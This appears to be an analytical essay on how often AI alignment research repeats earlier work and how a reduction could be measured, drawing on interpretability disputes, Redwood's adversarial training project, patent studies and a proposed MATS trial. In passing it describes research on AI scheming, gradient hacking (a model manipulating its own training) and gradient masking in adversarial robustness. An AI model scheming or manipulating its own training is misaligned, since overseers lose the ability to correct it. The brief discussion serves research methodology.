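Several accusations concern a neighbouring field rather than an earlier version of a result. For example, the critic argued that explaining a network amounts to writing a program that describes what it does, so researchers should read about program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. People in that field already know that their methods struggle with large problems. Other researchers have found ways to turn neural networks into decision trees or simple programs.

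One commenter called it "far too strong" to describe this as reinvention. Another pointed out that interpretability researchers had long compared their work to reverse-engineering software. The critic replied that they had borrowed the analogy but none of the methods, and admitted that the existing methods had not yet scaled up or proved useful for many practical problems. Interpretability researchers who read about those methods might mainly have learned what to expect when they moved from toy networks to large ones.

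The dispute over finite factored sets is similar. Most work on causality builds on Judea Pearl's, which starts with a list of variables, such as whether it rained and whether the grass is wet. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician whose work on this appeared on the forums, wanted a theory that doesn't take the variables for granted. For example, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes. A person could describe each outcome by the first coin and the second coin, or by the first coin and whether the two match. Either pair identifies the outcome. Finite factored sets are a way to reason about such alternative descriptions, and to infer from patterns of independence which facts come before others.

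Academics who study causal representation learning also ask where the variables should come from, for instance when a system sees only the pixels of an image. One commenter complained that forum discussions of causality had rarely gone beyond Pearl's textbook, and linked to a 2021 survey of this newer field. A defender of Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets looked at the survey and found the problem described there, but no solution. The first commenter then clarified that the academics had not already produced Garrabrant's theory, but that hundreds of them were working on the same question and the posts on finite factored sets didn't mention them.

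The defender replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had deliberately extended it. That is a good answer to the charge that he was ignorant of Pearl, but it doesn't show that he knew the newer field. An earlier answer is more likely when hundreds of people are working on a question, but their number doesn't show that one exists. Neither side identified a theorem that appears in both bodies of work, so the case doesn't yet count as rediscovery. An expert in causal representation learning could settle more of the dispute by reading Garrabrant's theorems than either commenter could by comparing the two fields' aims.

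Researchers can also repeat another field's mistakes. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences, but video later showed that many of his signs copied ones his teacher had just made. The paper warns that a close-knit group of researchers who already expect scheming may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. It takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for more careful experiments. A search for earlier work on AI deception wouldn't find this precedent, because it comes from research on apes.

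### A few weeks at Redwood

The clearest account of lost time comes from another Redwood project, which tried to train a language model never to continue a story by describing an injury. The project used adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those failures. Attackers could use any input, which is harder to defend against than the small changes to an image that academics usually study. The project led to a NeurIPS paper in 2022, but the model still sometimes failed on randomly chosen prompts.

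Anonymous reviewers of Redwood's work argued that its lack of success was unsurprising after almost a decade of failed defences, and that a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money. An academic who had advised Redwood partly disagreed. He said that almost any ambitious project looks hopeless in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful ones. He thought the problem was worth attempting, and that Redwood's mistake was taking too long to notice that its approaches weren't working.

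After the NeurIPS paper, Redwood spent several months on simpler versions of the problem before giving up. The adviser thought it should have given up after one or two months. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with the literature, and gave the example of Redwood "being stuck on something for a few weeks" when it was equivalent to a standard problem. He also had the impression that Redwood cared considerably more about related work afterwards.

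The adviser called the standard problem "gradient hacking", which in alignment usually means that a model manipulates its own training. He may have meant gradient masking, a well-known difficulty in research on adversarial attacks. Attackers often find inputs that fool a model by using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the model's weaknesses, so the attack fails and the model looks safer than it is. If he did mean gradient masking, even the description of the episode shows how easily terms get mixed up between the two fields.

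The adviser's account supports only the claim that reading would have let Redwood's team fail faster, saving a few weeks. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the whole project, which the reviewers' criticism could suggest reading would have saved. The reviewers later said they didn't object to the choice of problem, and they accepted that too much reading beforehand can lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily.

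The best time for this search was probably when the team got stuck. A novelty check at the start would not have helped, just as it would not have helped the researcher who had two hundred classifiers. Suppose two people, each working 40 hours a week, were stuck for three weeks. If after the first week they had spent 4 hours between them describing the symptoms to a specialist who had an even chance of recognising the problem, they would have saved an expected 80 of the remaining 160 hours. These numbers are invented, but 80 hours is so much more than 4 that moderate changes to them wouldn't affect the conclusion. A language model might now be able to take the specialist's place.

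### Two interpretability communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace many of these disputes to the existence of two communities. Academics in natural language processing (NLP) were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop in 2018, and the subject got its own track at the field's main conference in 2020.

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images at the time highlighted the pixels that affected a model's answer, and he wanted a name for studying the computation itself. His approach was new for image models, but when he and his colleagues moved to language models in 2021, academics had been pursuing similar aims there for years. The community that grew up around the work of Olah's group largely didn't engage with those academics.

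Until the middle of 2023, most mechanistic research appeared on forums and blogs, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops, so many academics didn't know that this community was growing. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Some people in alignment also opposed publishing interpretability results because they feared that the results would help developers build dangerous AI faster. For them, staying away from academic venues was a deliberate choice unrelated to the effort of writing papers.

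The separation shows in how people teach the subject. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who reads everything they list still misses the first five years of work. One guide credited activation patching, which replaces activity in one run of a network with activity from another, to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that two groups, one of them Geiger's, had first applied it to neural networks in 2020. The technique is also called an interchange intervention, and Redwood called it a "resampling ablation", so someone looking for earlier uses has to search for at least three names.

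After mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences in 2023, academics complained more openly about repeated work. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion welcomed one paper on controlling language models through their internal representations as important work, but said it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". These remarks show that specialists saw overlap, but people posting on social media seldom specify which claim is old.

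Saphra and Wiegreffe regard some of the newcomers' work as new. Academics had already described what individual attention heads do, which are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The mechanistic researchers went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, which excited academics. Their community also brought money, students and public attention to the whole field.

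That success has changed the vocabulary again. Many academics now call their own work mechanistic, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the word, ranging from research that establishes causes inside a network to any interpretability research. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" will therefore find more academic work from recent years, but it will still miss older papers on the same methods because they don't contain the phrase.

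### Finding, understanding or willingness

The table groups the cases by what probably went wrong. "No estimate" means that nobody in the dispute gave a figure for lost time, though time may still have been lost.

| Case | Type | Likely obstacle | Known cost | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and entanglement | Renaming, partial overlap | Relating; the researchers seem to have known the older work | One researcher reported confusion | A paragraph linking the terms |
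| Softmax linear unit | Old principle, new formula | Unclear | No estimate | A fuller related-work section |
| Contrast-consistent search | Renaming, partial overlap | Finding or relating | No estimate | A survey of probing; the usual name |
| Causal scrubbing | Partial overlap, missing citation | Relating; the team knew the work and forgot to cite it | No estimate | A prompt to name the closest prior work before posting |
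| Program synthesis | Possible missed tools | Recognising their relevance | No estimate | An explanation written for interpretability researchers |
| Finite factored sets | Shared question, no repeated result identified | Unclear | No estimate | A reader from the neighbouring field |
| Redwood's adversarial training | Missed solution to a sub-problem | Finding or recognising a standard problem | A few weeks | A specialist or a language-model search when stuck |
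| Activation patching | Renaming, wrong attribution | Finding; guides started too late | No estimate | A guide that covers earlier research |

None of these cases is a proven exact duplicate. The most common failure is that authors didn't explain how their work related to something similar, and in at least one case they already knew about the similar work. Better search wouldn't have fixed that, but asking them for the closest prior work might have, and would have taken a few minutes. This would mostly have helped readers, though, whereas the one documented delay to a team's own research came from a problem that the team didn't recognise.

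The evidence probably exaggerates how often authors already knew the earlier work. A team that knew about it can easily answer a critic by saying how its own work differs, but a team that has just learned of a five-year-old precedent has a strong reason to say nothing, and may not remember exactly how long it spent repeating it. We learn that a team didn't know about earlier work mainly when someone unusually candid, such as Redwood's adviser, mentions it.

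Unwillingness to read is even harder to identify in a particular case. The critic had often heard the advice to work first and read later. Someone who follows it may miss a paper she could easily have found, and afterwards this looks just like a failed search. The two obstacles also reinforce each other. A newcomer who has never seen a useful academic paper on her topic will reasonably conclude that such papers aren't worth reading, and she will then see even fewer of them.

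### Why these cases don't give a rate

We can't estimate from these examples what share of alignment research repeats earlier work, because the critic chose them to support an argument and didn't list the papers that turned out to be original. Five papers with serious overlap could be half of the ten someone checked or the worst 2.5 per cent of two hundred she skimmed, and readers couldn't tell which from the examples alone.

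Critics notice overlap with the fields they know. An expert on entanglement will catch a post that repeats entanglement research but may miss one that repeats an economics paper. Critics also tend to write about prominent work, which comes from experienced teams whose colleagues can warn them about overlap. A newcomer's post that repeats an old result may have few readers, none of whom recognise the result. The true rate of repeated work could therefore be higher or lower than a list of famous cases suggests.

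Even a reliable rate of repeated work in alignment would need a baseline. One commenter observed that, with hindsight, anyone can find an older version of almost any academic paper's main idea. If mainstream machine-learning papers overlap with earlier work just as often, forums aren't the cause, and making forum authors follow conference rules probably wouldn't help.

The number of cases also depends on how a case is defined. Superposition could be one case, because one group introduced the word, or dozens, because many later posts built on that group's work without mentioning entanglement. Counting it once would leave out most of the time that may have been lost, but counting every later post would include many that reported new experiments, where using the newer name did no harm.

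## How a reduction in rediscovery could be measured

Testing any of the four remedies would require counting repeated projects among researchers who had the remedy and among similar researchers who didn't. No published study of alignment research seems to have made this comparison, or to have compared the same community before and after a change. The groups of similar texts that Kirchner and colleagues found don't show how many projects were repeated, because two works in the same group may not share a method or a research agenda.

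### Numbers that don't measure it

The people who run these projects usually report what is easy to count, such as entries in the distillation contest or visitors to AISafety.info. Neither figure measures whether anyone's research changed.

Citations and reference lists have the same problem, although they look more relevant. If a forum required fifteen references in every post, the average list might grow from four to fifteen through copied references, while just as many projects repeated earlier work.

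All these figures also omit the best outcome, where a researcher finds the earlier paper in time and drops the project. A study of rediscovery therefore has to follow projects from the start.

### What to count

The rediscovery rate is the share of projects that rediscover work published before they began. Projects are a better unit to count than posts, since one project can lead to ten posts. Researchers should also record at the start of a project what earlier work they know of and whether they intend a replication, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this after a critic points out the earlier work.

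The rate also depends on which projects are in the denominator. Suppose 100 people each start a project. Twenty of the projects would repeat earlier work, but a search leads 8 of those 20 people to stop in the first week. Of the 92 projects that continue, 12 are repeats, or 13 per cent. But the 8 people who stopped will start other projects, which may also be repeats, so the study should follow them to their next project.

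Anyone measuring rediscovery must also decide how much overlap counts as a repeat. In Gupta and Pruthi's audit of machine-written research documents, 36 per cent scored high enough to count as copied, including unconfirmed cases. Another 32 per cent scored 3 out of 5, meaning a fair resemblance to existing methods without an exact match. Counting those too would have raised the share to 68 per cent, so two studies with different thresholds could report very different rates for the same projects.

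### Ways to estimate the rate

The most direct method is a blind expert audit. Specialists read a description of each project that hides the author's name and whether she had the remedy, then look for earlier work that contains the project's main claim. They can recognise an idea under another name, which is the hardest part of the search. But they know only some fields, and their time is limited. Gupta and Pruthi think their audit probably missed cases for that reason. They also asked source authors to check only the high scores, which corrects false alarms but not missed matches.

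Auditors should have to name a specific earlier work, because a general novelty score doesn't measure rediscovery. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examined conference papers that reviewers had agreed were very novel or not at all novel. The conference had accepted almost all of the first group and rejected almost all of the second. One automated system agreed well with the reviewers' scores. It agreed just as well after Liu and Zhai replaced its summary of the related literature with one written for a different, randomly chosen paper, so it was apparently scoring how good each paper sounded.

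*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, points out that an assessor can call a work new after finding nothing similar, but has to name a particular earlier paper to call it not new. When a search misses that paper, the work is counted as new, so an audit will tend to report too few rediscoveries.

Software can instead measure how closely each project's text resembles earlier texts. This takes little enough computation to run on a whole forum, and it applies the same standard to every post. Liu and Zhai tested several such measures by adding a copy or paraphrase of a paper to the collection of earlier work and checking whether the paper's novelty score fell, as it should. A score based only on the distance to the most similar paper fell for practically every exact copy and 99 per cent of paraphrases.

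Liu and Zhai then tested the same measure on 197 real cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. It detected the earlier paper in only 25 per cent of them. The earlier paper was typically about the eighth most similar to the disputed one, so adding it didn't change the distance to the nearest paper. They estimate that using the nearest twenty papers would detect it in more than half of the cases.

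OpenNovelty, a system that uses language models to compare a paper's contributions with earlier work, did better on a test with planted claims. Liu and Zhai spread a paper's claims across several earlier papers, and OpenNovelty correctly identified planted work in 76 to 78 per cent of cases. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. Liu and Zhai didn't test it on the reviewers' 197 cases.

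Text similarity has another drawback for testing these remedies. If a survey leads authors to write "probe" instead of inventing their own terms, their posts will resemble earlier papers more closely. The software could then report more repetition because authors renamed fewer ideas.

A third approach is to wait for other people to find precedents, as they did for 24 of the 81 supposedly new solutions on the wiki of Erdős problems. This yields real cases with almost no work for those running the study. But obscure projects get little scrutiny, and recent ones have had less time to attract it. Suppose 20 of every 100 projects are repeats, and each year readers spot a quarter of those not yet spotted. They will have found about 9 of the 20 after two years, but only 5 after one. Comparing last year's projects with those from the year before would then show a fall of nearly half, even though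 the rate of repeats had not changed. Comparing projects at the same age avoids this error.

The last method gives participants projects whose precedent only the organiser knows. Gupta and Pruthi tested software this way, using disguised papers. To test researchers, an organiser might hand out a proposal for work already published in a statistics paper and see who finds the paper. The organiser can then count the cases participants missed instead of estimating them.

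A test with planted cases measures how well people find precedents, but not how often they need to. The planted cases may also be too easy. One similarity measure, for example, caught 99 per cent of paraphrases but only 25 per cent of reviewers' examples.

### Detection bias

A change in how well auditors find rediscoveries can hide a change in how many there are. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are rediscoveries and the auditors catch 30 per cent of them, so they report 6. The field then adopts better search tools, and the true number falls to 15. The auditors use the same tools and now catch 80 per cent, so they report 12. Rediscovery has fallen by a quarter, but the reported number has doubled, so the tools appear to have increased rediscovery.

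This is a particular danger with language-model search, because it helps both researchers and auditors find earlier work. The error can also go the other way. If the auditors tire and check the second set of projects less carefully, a useless remedy will look like a success.

The simplest protection is to audit both sets at the same time, in random order, with the same people and tools. The auditors should count only work that was available when each project began. They should also see each project without its related-work section and comments, because the references cited by an author who has searched make any overlap easier to find.

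That makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how many cases the auditors miss. To estimate this, the organisers could mix in 20 known repeats. If the auditors catch 6 of those, their catch rate is about 30 per cent. Six reported cases among the other projects would then suggest a true number of about 20 (6/0.3). This estimate is rough because there are so few planted projects. Catching 6 of 20 is compatible with a catch rate of about 12 to 54 per cent, so the true number could be anywhere from 11 to 50.

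Two auditors who work separately offer another check. Suppose one finds 10 repeats, the other finds 8, and they have 4 in common. The second auditor found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second catches 40 per cent of repeats and that there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total. The calculation assumes that what one auditor misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If neither of them reads economics, both will miss the same precedents and the estimate will be too low, so it helps to choose auditors from different fields.

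### What happened when patents appeared earlier

Economists have measured duplication directly in patents, where a change in US law made earlier work public sooner. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Applications filed from 29 November 2000 became public 18 months after filing, unless the applicant gave up foreign protection to keep the application secret.

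Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimated that the new law brought publication forward by about two years. In the journal version (2023), they put it at about a year and a half. They studied 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 that each had a European "twin" covering the same invention. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the twins show what would probably have happened to the US patents without the law.

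Hegde and colleagues measured overlap between patents by comparing the technical categories that patent offices assign to them. The score is 1 if two patents have the same mix of categories and 0 if they share none. If one patent belongs entirely to category A and another is split equally between A and B, the score is about 0.71. They scored each patent against those that other owners filed in the same broad area 19 to 36 months later, and ranked the scores.

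Among the most similar pairs, at the 95th percentile, overlap fell by 0.013 relative to the European twins, or 2.1 per cent of its average level. At the median it rose by 0.013, a larger proportional change of 12 per cent because the starting level was much lower. Hegde and colleagues take this to mean that inventors moved away from near-duplicates and borrowed more from less similar work. They think the measured fall is probably an underestimate, because the extra borrowing raised overlap at every level.

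Citations from later patents rose by 14.7 per cent over ten years. Counting only citations would have shown that earlier publication spread knowledge, but not whether duplication fell.

Publication in the US made a difference even though US inventors could already have read the European versions. The delay before a US patent's first citation fell by 20 per cent relative to its European counterpart and by 37 per cent relative to a Japanese one, which Hegde and colleagues attribute partly to language. An alignment result posted where academics don't look, or written in terms they don't use, may likewise be public without helping them much.

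Shared categories are a coarse sign of duplication, because two inventions can belong to the same categories and do different things. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) measures the same law's effects more directly. A patent examiner who finds a claim old or obvious names the earlier patent that blocks it. The paper counts how often each patent blocked later applications, and finds that earlier publication reduced this number by 2.9 to 14.3 per cent, depending on the method.

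Lück and colleagues also guarded against a form of detection bias. If examiners had begun to cite these patents less often for every purpose, the number of blocked claims would have fallen without any fall in duplication. European examiners label each citation by type, so Lück and colleagues could check the share of citations that blocked a claim. That share fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points for patents filed within a month of the change. It did not fall significantly for patents whose owners had opted for secrecy, once the researchers had matched them with similar older patents.

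Even this measure does not directly measure repeated research. Lawyers who can read a rival's application may leave out claims that would fail, while their engineers keep repeating the rival's work. Lück and colleagues accept that, in the extreme case, the law saved only the time spent writing and rejecting claims.

Alignment has no examiner who compares every new project with earlier work and names the closest match. The patent results also suggest that any reduction in rediscovery would be modest. A law that affected most US patents reduced these measures of duplication by roughly 2 to 14 per cent, and an effect of that size would be very hard to detect in a field with a few hundred new projects a year.

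### A trial in a mentorship programme

A mentorship programme could randomly assign some participants to search the literature before they start. MATS would suit this because its fellows begin together, and its research managers, who already meet most of them every week, could record hours.

Each fellow would first spend a few hours writing down their question, expected main claim and method. The organisers would then assign half the fellows to a structured search of up to ten hours. It would include a language-model search, a question about what other fields call the problem, and a short written comparison with the closest prior work. The other fellows would start as usual and log any searching they chose to do. Two weeks later, all the fellows would write down their plans again.

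After the programme, assessors who didn't know which group each fellow was in would look for the closest prior work to each original plan and each finished project. They would do their own search for both groups and spend the same time on each. If two assessors each spent three hours on each of 120 original plans, the plans alone would take 720 hours, and the finished projects would add to that.

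The bigger difficulty is the number of fellows. If a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other repeat earlier work, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01, or about 200. The table applies it to several invented cases.

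| Outcome | Usual start | Structured search | Fellows needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery halves | 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| Rediscovery halves from a lower level, or assessors catch only half of the cases above | 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| Rediscovery halves, but half of the usual-start group search just as well anyway | 15% | 10% | about 680 |
| Rediscovery falls by a tenth | 20% | 18% | about 6,000 |
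| Fellows change their plans | 10% | 30% | about 60 |

MATS had 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, its largest cohort so far. Detecting even the most favourable of the rediscovery cases would take four cohorts of that size, and detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would take eight. A trial with a single cohort would detect a halving from 20 to 10 per cent only about one time in three, so a negative result would be very weak evidence against a reduction of that size. The organisers could combine several cohorts or programmes, as long as they randomised within each one, so that any improvement in search tools affected both groups.

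These figures are for fellows who have separate projects and don't influence one another. But some fellows work together, and a mentor who hears about a paper from one fellow will probably mention it to the next. Assigning whole mentor groups instead of individual fellows would prevent this, but it requires more people because fellows with the same mentor tend to have similar results. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.1 between fellows in a group, the number needed rises by 30 per cent, from 60 to 78 in the last row. Some MATS mentors choose the project themselves, and they would have to do the search or at least be willing to change the project in response to it.

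Changed plans are a more practical first outcome to measure than prevented rediscoveries. They should be more common, since a fellow may also change course because she has found a better method or a flaw in her data. They happen within weeks, whereas many projects are extended by 6 to 12 months and wouldn't be ready to audit for a year or more. Assessors can also compare two short plans without having to find every precedent in the literature.

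A fellow may change her plan without improving it. Fellows who have spent ten hours searching may feel that they ought to change something, and some may drop a good project because it superficially resembles an existing paper. The organisers should therefore ask each fellow who changes her plan what prompted the change, and have a specialist judge whether the paper she names covers her claim or improves her method. They should report mistaken changes separately from useful ones, along with the hours each group spent searching.

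If hardly any fellows in the search group changed their plans, recruiting 400 fellows to measure rediscovery would have little point, because fellows who keep their plans will repeat whatever they were already going to repeat. If many changed their plans for good reasons, the organisers would have a realistic estimate of the effect to expect and could work out how large the next trial needed to be.
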